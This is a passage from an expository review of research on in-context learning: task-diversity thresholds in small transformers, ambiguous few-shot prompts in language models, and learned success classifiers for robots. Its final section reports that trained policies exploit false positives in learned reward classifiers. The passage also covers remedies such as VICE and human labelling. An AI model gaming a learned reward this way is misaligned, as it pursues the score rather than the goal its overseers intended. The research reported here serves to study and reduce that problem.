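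The equation follows from Bayes' rule, which adds the log odds from the data to the log odds from the prior. A predictor's loss measures how improbable it makes the data, so each effective step of training adds ΔL(D) to the log odds of memorizing. To count effective steps, the researchers assume that a network's loss falls as a power law, with an excess of A/n^α at step n, where A is a constant. Summing this over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). For the prior, they give each predictor a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), which favors simpler predictors, as did the ideal learner that put little weight on arbitrary lists of animal pictures.

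The probability of memorizing is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the model's prediction is the average of M's and G's predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalizes. The evidence for memorizing then builds up for as long as M fits better. Setting η to zero gives the step at which memorizing takes over:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

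More tasks make M more complex, which raises the numerator. They also reduce M's advantage in fit, which shrinks the denominator, because the longer the list of tasks, the less a learner's predictions improve from having it. If α is 0.5 and doubling the number of tasks doubles the penalty and halves the advantage, N* becomes 16 times as large. N* also grew faster than the number of tasks in the urn experiments. On this account, the task diversity threshold may simply be the number of tasks at which memorizing takes longer than anyone trains the network.

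The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of N and D and holding out the rest to check the model. They repeated this for 72 versions of the experiment, varying the sequence length, network width and number of dimensions. In linear regression, the model accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. Its mean agreement with the networks was 0.92 in the labeling setting, and its mean rank correlation with them was 0.97 in the urn setting. Leaving out any of the three parameters made the fit worse.

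This is impressive for three parameters, but the measure of complexity is crude because the size of a compressed program doesn't show which operations are easy for a transformer. In three of the labeling experiments, the researchers had to multiply the size of G's program by five to get a good fit. They also fitted the model only to sequences from training tasks, so it might not predict answers on new tasks.

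Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted β was lower. For a memorizing predictor of 10,000 bits and a generalizing predictor of 1,000 bits, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the difference K_M^β − K_G^β from 68 to 24. If α is 0.5 and nothing else changes, memorizing then takes over about eight times sooner. A wide network behaves as if complexity carried a smaller penalty, presumably because it has more room for a table of tasks. But the researchers fitted β to each network's behavior, so the lower β is more a description of the effect of width than an explanation.

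### Does generalization last?

Raventós and colleagues found that below the threshold, their small transformers approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. Networks above the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression, even when the researchers quadrupled the length of training to two million steps, so they concluded that further training only brings such networks closer.

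Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this conclusion in an appendix they call a refutation. They object that Raventós and colleagues looked only at the distance from the generalizing predictor. In their own experiments, regression networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster.

A network can move closer to the generalizing predictor and the memorizing predictor at the same time. For example, if the two predictors are 10 units apart, a network could move from 5 units away from the generalizing one and 9 from the memorizing one to 4 and 7. On Wurgaft and colleagues' scale, where 0 means generalizing and 1 means memorizing, it would go from 0.30 to 0.35. They expect such networks to memorize eventually, though this might require very long training.

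The two sets of measurements are compatible, because a network that is still approaching ridge regression is becoming a better generalizer, whatever its position on the relative scale. The disagreement is about what would happen after the experiments stopped, and Wurgaft and colleagues' evidence on this is mixed. They trained networks on 256 and 512 urns for up to ten million steps to look for late memorization, and the last crossovers came later than their equation predicted. When they kept the size of the training steps constant, some networks stopped moving towards the memorizing predictor well before reaching it.

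### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute the threshold to how fast a network learns each solution. They gave each item in a random set a random label of +1 or −1. Every sequence showed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one of the items without its label. The network could find the item earlier in the sequence and read off its label, which also works for new items, or it could recall the label from its weights. They tested the first ability with new items and the second with familiar items that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

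When the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorized the labels and never learned to look them up, but it did learn to when the set had far more. To test whether limited capacity to memorize explained this change, Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorizing part of the network separately on sets of 500 to 50,000 items. It could memorize all of them, including sets five times the threshold size, so a lack of capacity was not the explanation. Larger sets did take longer to memorize, with the time growing as the number of items to the power of 0.7.

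They concluded that the two circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular computations) compete to form first, because training changes a circuit only while errors remain to correct. If the network finishes memorizing first, few errors remain to train the look-up circuit, and if the look-up circuit forms first, memorizing becomes very slow.

The time the look-up circuit takes to form is proportional to the length of the sequences. This account therefore predicts that the threshold rises as the length to the power of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The researchers measured an exponent of 1.41, which means that doubling the length makes the threshold about 2.7 times higher.

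Chance also affects the outcome near the threshold. The researchers trained about 250 networks on 9,666 items, each from a different random starting point. Some learned to look up labels fairly early and others never did, with few in between. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation can't account for this split because it gives a single mixture of the two predictors for each combination of N and D.

A chance imbalance in the data can determine whether a network learns the look-up rule. In an ordinary sequence, one label is usually slightly more common than the other, so the repeated item is slightly more likely to have that label. This imbalance isn't part of the rule, but it pushes the network's weights toward the rule early in training. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every sequence exactly 50 of each label, far fewer networks learned the rule.

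Nguyen and Reddy's account also explains transient generalization, in which a network learns to generalize and later loses the ability. After the look-up circuit forms, the network continues to memorize very slowly. If weight decay keeps shrinking the look-up circuit, the circuit fades once the network can do the task from memory. In their simplified model, a network without this shrinking would keep the ability to generalize. They allow that capacity could still matter in other networks.

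### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs of both speed and capacity at work. Their sequences moved among ten states, with the chance of each next state depending only on the current one. A task was a table of these chances, known as a Markov chain. All their networks began by predicting from how often each state had appeared so far. What they did next depended on the number of chains in training:

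- With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to memorize the chains.
- With between about 94 and 7,000, they suddenly learned the general rule, which is to find earlier appearances of the current state and count what came next. With enough further training they memorized the chains after all.
- With more than about 7,000, they learned the general rule and, the researchers believe, would keep it indefinitely.

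Two interventions support the race explanation for the lower threshold. Slowing only the learning of the general rule roughly doubled the threshold, although the network's architecture, and therefore its capacity, had not changed. Speeding up memorization by feeding the identity of the current chain into a late layer of the network raised the threshold tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to come from the networks' limited capacity. The researchers measured how long a network generalized before its training error fell below the lowest error the general rule alone could achieve. A network can get below that level only by doing some memorizing. The time this took grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, it would be 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Near 7,000 chains, the networks also seemed unable to store and retrieve individual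 chains reliably.

If this is right, learning speed determines whether a network generalizes at all, and capacity determines whether it keeps generalizing. Wurgaft and colleagues would then be right about networks trained on a moderate number of tasks, and Raventós and colleagues about networks trained on a great many. But the upper threshold is an extrapolation. Training error was still slowly falling during these long runs, so a network that seems to have settled on the general rule might memorize its training tasks later.

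Gibson and colleagues also looked at how the networks memorized. A memorizing network condensed each sequence into a list of numbers that identified the chain it came from. When the researchers swapped in the list from another chain's sequence, the network made its predictions from that other chain. It was recognizing a familiar task and applying what it had stored about it. Such a network can appear flexible because it handles any number of new sequences from familiar tasks, but it fails on tasks it hasn't seen.

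### When generalization comes second

In these experiments, generalization often came first and memorization later. The order is reversed in grokking, where a network first gets every training example right but does badly on new ones, then generalizes perfectly after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) also explains this with two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it supports the right answer more strongly for the same total size of weights. Weight decay favors efficient circuits, so the network eventually relies on the generalizing one.

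Memorizing becomes less efficient as the number of training examples grows, because the circuit has more to store, while the general rule's efficiency stays the same. Varma and colleagues inferred that the two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. They used this theory to predict two new effects, which they then demonstrated. In "ungrokking", a network goes from perfect accuracy on new examples back to low accuracy. In "semi-grokking", a network generalizes late and only partly.

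The different order makes sense if the time a network takes to learn a solution is separate from that solution's long-term advantage. In grokking, both circuits get the training examples right, so which one prevails can depend on efficiency. In the regression and urn experiments, the memorizing predictor fits the training data better, and this advantage can eventually outweigh its complexity. Weight decay lowered the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, as one would expect if it makes a long list of tasks harder to retain.

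### An exact threshold in a simpler network

For a very simple network, theorists can calculate the threshold instead of measuring it. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a single transformer layer stripped of most of its nonlinear parts, again on linear regression. With d inputs and k training tasks, what matters is the ratio κ = k/d. They calculated the gap between the network's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks when d is very large. As the sequences become longer and the training data more plentiful, the gap approaches

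(1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ is less than 1, and 0 if κ is greater than 1

where ρ is the variance of the noise and c is a fixed ratio between the amount of training data and the length of the sequences. The threshold is therefore exactly one task per input. With almost no noise and half as many tasks as inputs, the gap is 0.5, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. With limited data and shorter sequences the change is less abrupt, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/κ once there are many tasks.

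One task per input is far fewer than the 2^14 or more that Raventós and colleagues' network needed for eight inputs. The stripped-down network is too simple to store a list of tasks. It applies the same matrix to every sequence, so it can learn little from its training tasks beyond the directions in which they vary. If there are fewer tasks than inputs, some directions are missing, and the network fails on the part of a new task that lies in those directions. A predictor that does memorize its training tasks needs exponentially many of them to eliminate the same error.

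In that calculation, tasks varied equally in every direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended it to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, and to tests that emphasize different directions from training. More training tasks reduced the error when training and tests emphasized similar directions, but could increase it when the tests emphasized directions that were weak in training. Presumably a network trained on more tasks learns to discount those weak directions more strongly.

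Letey and colleagues also found that training on the test distribution is not always best. With few training tasks, a network can do better if the tasks concentrate on the most important directions, because it learns those well instead of learning all of them poorly. Too much concentration hurts performance, and the benefit shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Their measure of mismatch also predicted how different tests would rank in difficulty for a more realistic two-layer transformer, with a correlation of 0.99. The effect of task diversity therefore depends on how the tasks differ and what the network is tested on, as well as on the number of tasks.

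### From prediction to goals

In most of these experiments, the training tasks are unlikely to share a misleading feature, because the researchers drew each task independently from the class they wanted the network to learn. The chance that 16 regression tasks drawn this way all have a positive first weight is 1 in 65,536. The owner of the household robot, however, took all ten photographs in one kitchen. If a learner's tasks all came from a single source with the same peculiarity, reaching a threshold of 2^15 tasks would not help, since the best general rule for that source might include the peculiarity.

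The intended rule in these experiments is also known and short. Ridge regression can be written in one line, so a bias towards simplicity helps the network find it. People's goals may be harder to express than the alternatives, as "on the tray" is harder to express than "near something red". In those cases, the same bias would work against the intended goal. No one can calculate the two predictors for a large language model answering a prompt either, because its training data is too large.

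Finally, these networks only predict. A network that infers the right weights for a new regression task has no preference about the output and no way to change it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning in many environments acts, so its training can also affect what it pursues.

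## Language models given a few examples in a prompt

Like the small transformers, large language models can learn a task in context. The user writes a few examples into the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and adds a new case for it to complete. The examples affect only how the model continues that one text.

*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the words "Albert Einstein was", which could continue with "physicist", "German" or "wise". If the prompt first describes Nikola Tesla as an inventor, Isaac Newton as a mathematician and Marie Curie as a chemist, "physicist" becomes much more likely. The model behaves roughly as if it averaged over the tasks the user might have in mind:

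P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, question) × P(task | examples)

The sum runs over all the tasks. The three examples give more weight to "name the occupation" and less to "name the nationality".

The examples still fit more than one task. The user might want each person's best-known occupation, or only a technical one. The two tasks give different answers for Margaret Thatcher, who worked as a chemist before she went into politics. Short lists are often ambiguous in this way because people tend to write down the first few examples that come to mind, and those are usually alike.

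### Four verbs that fit two rules

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) builds ambiguous prompts from English verbs that have the same form in the past and present. Suppose a prompt contains four of these verbs and then asks about "walk":

| Input | Output in the prompt | "Repeat the word" | "Give the past tense" |
|---|---|---|---|
| put | put | put | put |
| cut | cut | cut | cut |
| hit | hit | hit | hit |
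| set | set | set | set |
| walk | (the model answers) | walk | walked |

Both rules fit all four examples and would also fit "shut" and "hurt", so the model's answer for "walk" depends on its inductive bias.

The user then adds a fifth example, "go → went". This rules out repeating the word, which would have given "go", and giving the past participle, which would have given "gone". Only the past tense is left, so the answer is "walked". The example "walk → walked" would also have ruled out repetition, but it fits both the past tense and the past participle. That ambiguity would matter if the user later asked about "sing", where the answer could be "sang" or "sung".

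A learner that allows for mistakes may need more than one such example. Suppose it assumes that one example in ten is wrong and starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of repetition over the past tense. Each example like "go → went" divides those odds by at least 9, so they fall to about 11 to 1 after the first example and 1.2 to 1 after the second. The third makes the past tense more likely.

Language models may keep several candidate tasks active at once. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) measured activity inside models that had to name the maker of a product, as in "Gmail: Google". Some prompts included the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea", in which the missile's maker is also its country. These prompts weakened the internal signals for naming the maker and activated those for naming the country.

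### People and models with two possible rules

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) compared people with the language models of the time on sentences that varied in two ways. For example, the subject could be a person or an animal, and the place could be indoors or outdoors. A person or model might see "The hawk is in the canyon" labeled X and "The director is in the museum" labeled Y, then have to label "The hiker is in the meadow". The correct label is X if the rule depends on the place and Y if it depends on the subject.

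When the instruction left out the category, people and most of the better models scored about 50% on the third sentence, as they should have. The exception was a task where the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation such as "is not". People got every answer right on that task, presumably because negations stand out to them. When the instruction named the category, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Only two models came close, both large versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did poorly.

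The researchers then withheld the category and showed up to 20 examples, with the two features varying independently. After the first example, each new one has an even chance of separating the two rules, so an ideal learner would know the rule after five examples in 15 cases out of 16. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the 96 people, though both fell well short of the ideal. The people may have become tired or bored, so this is weak evidence that the model was the better reasoner. (Further training on 272 ambiguous examples brought the original GPT-3 up to the same level, while training on unambiguous ones did nothing for it.)

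In a more practical test, Tamkin and colleagues also asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named employees. Both examples in the prompt had Japanese names and used a data center in Japan. When a new employee's name was not Japanese, the model sometimes kept the Japanese data center and sometimes chose another. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example that paired a name of the same origin with the Japanese data center, the model almost always chose that data center for other names of that origin. A user could easily miss a wrong location, because it is one short item in a long command.

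### Which feature the model prefers

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied which of two features a model uses when both fit the examples equally well. In one test, eight positive movie reviews were labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews were labeled 0, so the label could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the subject. They then tested the model on 1,200 items where the two features pointed to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

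Both versions of GPT-3 strongly tended to classify reviews by the opinion expressed rather than by almost any other feature, including length and final punctuation mark. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, further training changed which rule the model took from the same examples. The original model, davinci, tended to use shallow features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while the instruction-trained text-davinci-002 tended to use the relation that the dataset was built to test.

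Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the other feature, the one the dataset was not about. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed it, averaged over datasets, where 50% means no preference:

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 31 |
| Labels that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 63 | 55 |
| An instruction naming the feature | 45 | 55 |
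| An explanation after each example | 61 | 64 |
| Half the examples replaced by disambiguating ones | 66 | 52 |

The last row is the most surprising, because text-davinci-002 still followed the intended rule only about half the time when eight of the sixteen examples contradicted its preferred one. A strong prior can't easily explain this, since eight such examples would shift the odds by a factor of 43 million for the learner that expects one mistake in ten. Si and colleagues suggest that the models were partly recognizing familiar tasks instead of working out the rule from the pairs.

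The averages combine very different results for different features. When the intended feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, an instruction raised text-davinci-002's score from 29% to 71%, and descriptive labels raised it to 96%. When the feature was whether the two sentences shared words, an instruction lowered the score slightly, to 35%.

A model may also prefer simpler rules. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first digit, or take the majority of three other digits. On strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly copied the first digit. In a second set of prompts, every label differed from the first digit, and GPT-4's answers matched the majority rule more often. This doesn't show that GPT-4 had worked out the majority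 rule, because reversing the first digit also fits those labels and gives the same answers on the test strings.

The preference for simplicity doesn't hold for every kind of problem. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models proposed explanations for sets of observations. Their explanations often fitted every observation but were more complicated than necessary.

### Copying the nearest example

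A model can also answer by repeating the label of the example most like the new case. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) called this the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. They had two open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), label product reviews "great" or "terrible".

When the examples were randomly selected reviews, replacing their correct labels with random ones made little difference. When the examples were the reviews most similar to the test review, random labels made the models much less accurate. When the researchers included the test review itself among the examples with a wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 74% of the time and GPT-NeoX 82%. With ordinary examples, each model mislabeled only about one review in six.

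Lyu and colleagues wanted to prompt models without any labeled data, by finding sentences similar to the test sentence and giving them random labels. Copying would ruin this method, so they looked for ways to reduce it:

- They drew the examples at random from the 4,096 most similar sentences instead of using only the closest ones, which made the examples more diverse.
- They used the sentences next to the closest ones in the original text, which tend to share a subject but not the wording.
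- They replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that the model could not repeat a label word for word.

Each of these helped. The second and third together raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 59% to 66% on six datasets whose subject matter the text collection covered, and from 56% to 68% on three others. Switching off the parts of the network that contribute most to copying raised accuracy most for prompts with the closest sentences, which supports copying as the cause.

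These labels were random, so copying could only do harm. With correct labels, the nearest example often has the right answer, and earlier researchers found that choosing similar examples improved accuracy. A model that copies will then seem to have learned the rule until it is given a case where a close match has a different label.

The rates for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are weak evidence about today's much larger models, but researchers still test for copying. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) describes a check for a cruder form, in which a model repeats the label of the latest example. The check counts how often this happens and compares the model's accuracy when the labels are true, shuffled or invented. A model that ignores the examples does equally well with true and shuffled labels, and only a model that learns the pairing from the prompt can beat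 chance with invented ones. Training can also make copying worse. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found more blind copying in models trained only on prompts full of similar examples than in models whose training prompts had contrasting ones.

### Choosing diverse examples, or hundreds of them

*The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested diversity using correctly labeled examples. On reading comprehension, methods that chose varied examples did better than methods that chose the examples closest to the question. The advantage remained substantial as the number of examples grew to ten, and it generally did not shrink much in larger models. The paper attributes the advantage to the closest examples repeating much of the same information, which makes the task harder to identify. Examples sometimes helped even when they didn't resemble the test questions. The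 exemplar model and the coverage account of human reasoning would not predict this, but it makes sense if the model can already do the task and only has to identify which task it is.

Early models could read only a few pages at a time, but later ones can take hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that studies have found substantial gains from prompts of this size on various tasks, usually with randomly chosen examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combined a large fixed set of examples with a few similar to the question. This method matched or beat the best alternative selection method, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

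Part of the benefit may come from the rare examples that a large random sample picks up. Suppose a misleading feature agrees with the intended rule in 95% of a dataset's examples. Sixteen random examples have a 44% chance of including no exceptions, while a hundred have a 0.6% chance. A larger sample doesn't help if the dataset has no exceptions, as with the red tray.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) varied the number of examples and their ambiguity separately. Its prompts contained two, four or eight examples from one of two pools. Examples in the first pool fitted several plausible rules, while those in the second pointed more clearly to a single rule. Models were consistently more accurate with the second pool, and its advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

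### What still holds for current models

More examples still help the strongest recent models when the task is unfamiliar. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three commercial models on networks of fruit names defined only in the prompt. The models had to name the fruit two steps to the right, without reasoning in writing first. Their accuracy improved a great deal as the number of examples rose from 0 to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%.

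A model given only one example can still copy it too closely. In the number game, people see one or more numbers and judge which others belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found that people who saw only 10 accepted some nearby numbers and some that followed a rule, such as multiples of 5. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it was given, but it found rules when given three numbers or two widely spaced ones.

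On familiar tasks, examples now matter much less than they did for GPT-3. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions no longer made strong models better at mathematics and mainly showed them how to format the answer. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), a single worked solution even lowered reasoning models' accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. *FewMMBench* (2026) found that examples gave little benefit to instruction-trained models that handle images as well as text. Eight examples were no better than four, and choosing similar examples worked no better than choosing random ones. In most of these tests the question already makes the task clear, so the examples have no ambiguity to resolve.

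Si and colleagues' main finding, that examples often fail to overcome a model's preferred feature, also held in a recent test with images. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined two or three objects in each picture, for example by placing them side by side or printing the name of one object over a photograph of another. They asked open models which word best described the picture, and tested both instructions and examples on four of these models, the largest with about 12 billion parameters. Telling the models to go by the printed word raised the share of answers that did so from 7% to 99% in Gemma-4-12B and from 12% to 99% in Qwen3.5-9B. Five examples that all followed the printed word raised the share to only 39% in Gemma and lowered it to 3% in Qwen.

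Some examples pushed the models toward the same choice regardless of which choice the examples showed. Without examples, the smaller Gemma-4-E4B chose the lower of two objects about half the time. It chose the lower object 95% of the time after five examples that picked the lower object, and just as often after five that picked the upper one.

The benefit from instructions has therefore grown much more than the benefit from examples since davinci, which gained nothing from instructions on average. Instructions still barely helped models to go by the object in a particular color channel, and Gavrikov and colleagues found that the models' internal representations carried little usable information about that feature. These models also had to answer immediately with a single letter, so larger models that reason first might make better use of the examples.

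When Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models to explain the pattern, they identified the printed-word rule in 74 to 100% of their explanations but followed it in only 3 to 35% of cases. Tamkin and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022, when models that applied a rule well often could not name it. A model's description of the rule therefore does not reliably show which rule it is using.

Current models can also still infer the wrong pattern from an example. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, gives an ambiguous Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples, the model gave the number of eggs. After one unrelated example, which asked for the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season, and after two examples it gave the incubation time. The first example may have suggested that the answer should be a date,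 though a single case is weak evidence. Schoch and Ji (2025) found a more systematic effect in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*. When the examples in different classes differed in length, models used length to predict the label. Suitable examples could also counteract a length bias acquired in training.

### Inferring a task on request

In all these experiments, the model infers what a user wants from the examples in a single prompt. A model that answers "walked" has inferred that the user wants the past tense, and it will repeat words instead if the next user's examples show repetition. These answers don't show what the model would pursue if nobody had asked it for anything, or whether it would resist a change of task.

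A model that finds the right rule from examples in a prompt could still learn a narrower one if trained on those examples. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared giving models new information in a prompt with training them further on the same information. The models sometimes generalized more broadly from the prompt.

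## Learned reward functions that overfit their examples

Learning the wrong rule from examples does more damage in a reward model than in a prompted language model. A language model that takes the wrong rule from a prompt gives some wrong answers, and the user can write a better prompt. A reward model is a function, learned from examples, that scores outcomes or answers, and engineers use those scores to train a policy. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highly, so if a surface feature raises the score, the policy is likely to learn to produce that feature.

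Suppose a success classifier for the cup and the tray wrongly accepts one scene in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random scenes has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But a robot that passes through 25,000 random scenes while practicing has a 92% chance of reaching at least one wrongly accepted scene, and it will learn to return there because the score is high. The problem is worse in real training, because the robot moves towards higher scores from the start instead of wandering at random.

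Singh and colleagues had their robot arm ask a person whether the scenes that the classifier scored highest were successes. Asking about the scenes where the classifier is least certain is standard, but it worked poorly because a policy exploits false positives, which are failures that the classifier scores as successes.

Most experiments with success classifiers date from 2018 to 2022 and used small networks with little prior knowledge of the world. They are outdated as a measure of what robots can do, but they show clearly where a learned goal comes from, because the researchers controlled nearly all of the networks' input.

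### Five pictures, after practice on other goals

In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) gave a robot a new goal using five pictures of success and none of failure. This was possible because they had already trained their classifier on many other goals.

The training set for arranging objects on a table had 122 tasks, such as putting one object to the left of another. Each task had about 25 pictures of success and 45 of failure. The researchers trained the network by meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In each round, they adjusted its weights slightly to fit a few success pictures from one task. They then tested the adjusted network on other success and failure pictures from that task, and changed the starting weights so that the next adjustment would work better.

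The practice pictures showed the robot's arm in random positions, and about a third of them included unrelated objects. A network could therefore learn, before it saw any new goal, that the position of the arm never matters. It couldn't learn this from five pictures alone if the arm was on the left in all of them. In this method, the diversity of the earlier tasks makes up for the lack of diversity in the five pictures, much as a person's knowledge of trays does.

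The method worked only for changes covered in training. The real robot failed most often because of unfamiliar objects nearby. In a simulated 3D world, agents told to go to a particular object succeeded in 78% of 45 trials, compared with 33% when the reward was pixel-by-pixel similarity to the closest of the five pictures.

The policies also exploited errors in the classifier. In a third experiment, a simulated gripper had to move a rope into a given shape. With the learned classifier, the median distance from the right shape was 0.27, compared with 0.54 for pixel similarity and 0.16 for a reward that used the rope's true position. In most tasks where the gripper did badly, the classifier still gave it a high score. All the pictures of failure came from practice on other shapes or from random movements, so the classifier was not corrected when the policy found a new way to score highly with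 the rope in the wrong shape.

### Using the learner's own attempts as failures

One remedy is to label whatever the policy is currently doing as a failure. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called VICE that does this. The user supplies states in which some event has happened, such as a block reaching its target. VICE then alternates between training a classifier to tell these states from the policy's latest attempts and training the policy using the classifier's output as the reward. If the policy finds a false positive, that state soon appears among the failures and its score drops.

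They compared VICE with a classifier trained once, using states from a random policy as failures. The table gives the average final distance from the goal for agents that were meant to stay at the goal once they reached it:

| Task | Success states given | Fixed failures from a random policy | Failures from the current policy (VICE) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a small maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
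| Walking 3 meters on four legs | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged agent whose classifier was trained on fixed failures ended up almost as far from the goal as it started. Those failures came from a random policy, which presumably never gets far, so they gave the classifier little information about the rest of the space. VICE even outperformed the true reward on the two harder tasks. The true reward was zero everywhere outside the goal region, while the learned score gave the agent some indication that it was getting closer.

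Using attempts as failures has a serious flaw, though, because some attempts succeed. An ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of success pictures and attempts tends towards the score

p(s) / (p(s) + q(s))

where p(s) is how common scene s is among the success pictures and q(s) is how common it is among the attempts. Suppose all the success pictures show a red tray. The robot puts the cup on the red tray in 40% of its attempts, on a blue tray in another 40%, and on the floor in the rest. The score is 1/1.4, or 0.71, for the red tray, and zero for both the blue tray and the floor. The blue tray is a success that the owner happened not to photograph, but the classifier learns to reject it as firmly as the floor. The same attempts that protect the classifier from exploitation push it towards copying, and only more varied success pictures can prevent this.

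In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues ran into this flaw when they trained an agent to follow instructions in a small grid world, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. Their reward model learned from instructions paired with pictures of the finished result, and used the agent's own attempts as examples of failure. As the agent improved, more of these attempts were actually successes, so the reward model got worse and so did the agent. They reduced the problem by discarding the 75% of attempts that the reward model scored highest and using only the rest as failures. The agent then succeeded 99.5% of the time. When they discarded fewer attempts, the agent learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

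Discarding the highest-scoring attempts is risky because they include any false positives that the policy has learned to exploit. Singh and colleagues instead asked a person which of some high-scoring scenes were real successes. Their results show that reliable success can require both the person's answers and the arm's own attempts, used as examples of failure. In the book task, the arm always succeeded with both, succeeded 60% of the time with only its own attempts, and never succeeded with only the person's answers. Draping a cloth was easier, and either source was enough.

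Bahdanau and colleagues also measured how many examples their method needed. With 8,000 pairs of instructions and results, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time. It needed more than 100,000 pairs to reach its best performance, which is a lot for a grid world with 990 possible instructions. But the reward model did generalize beyond its examples. When the researchers left a tenth of the instructions out of training, the agent followed those as well as the ones it had trained on.

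A second task had 390 million correct results, because the agent could build each shape anywhere on the grid, in any orientation. The researchers trained on a random 100,000 of them, about one in 3,900. The agent then succeeded in 92% of trials with four blocks, but in only 24% when four blocks of another color were added. The researchers noted that it still tended to build the right shape, but the other blocks obstructed it.

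### How often the person was there

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, skipped the separate reward model. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier to predict whether an action will lead to success later on. If C is the classifier's output, then Q = C/(1 − C) estimates the chance of future success, and training pushes it towards

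Q(now) = (1 − γ) × P(success now) + γ × average Q(next step)

where γ is slightly less than 1 and gives later success less weight. With γ at 0.99, a state where success is certain and lasting has a Q of 1, and a state that will certainly lead there in 100 steps has a Q of 0.37. The agent can therefore tell that it is making progress long before it succeeds.

Training raises the classifier's output on the success examples and lowers it on everything the agent has experienced, except where the next step already looks promising. If training didn't lower the output, the classifier could output "success" everywhere and still fit every example. Adding states from the start of the task as definite failures made no difference on one task and worsened performance on another, so ordinary experience seems to have provided enough contrast with the success examples.

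The researchers gave the agent 200 examples of success for each of seven simulated tasks, and the method outperformed all the earlier methods they tried, including VICE. It performed similarly with only 100 examples for reaching, 20 for pushing and 1 for opening a drawer. These agents received positions as numbers, which have far fewer surface features than a photograph of a kitchen. A drawer also slides along a single line, so one example may be almost enough to show what "open" means.

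No number of success examples can determine how good each kind of success is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a state counts as success is proportional to how common the state is among the success examples, divided by how often the person was in that state overall, which the examples don't record. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including VICE, relied on the unstated assumption that the person visits each state as often as the robot does.

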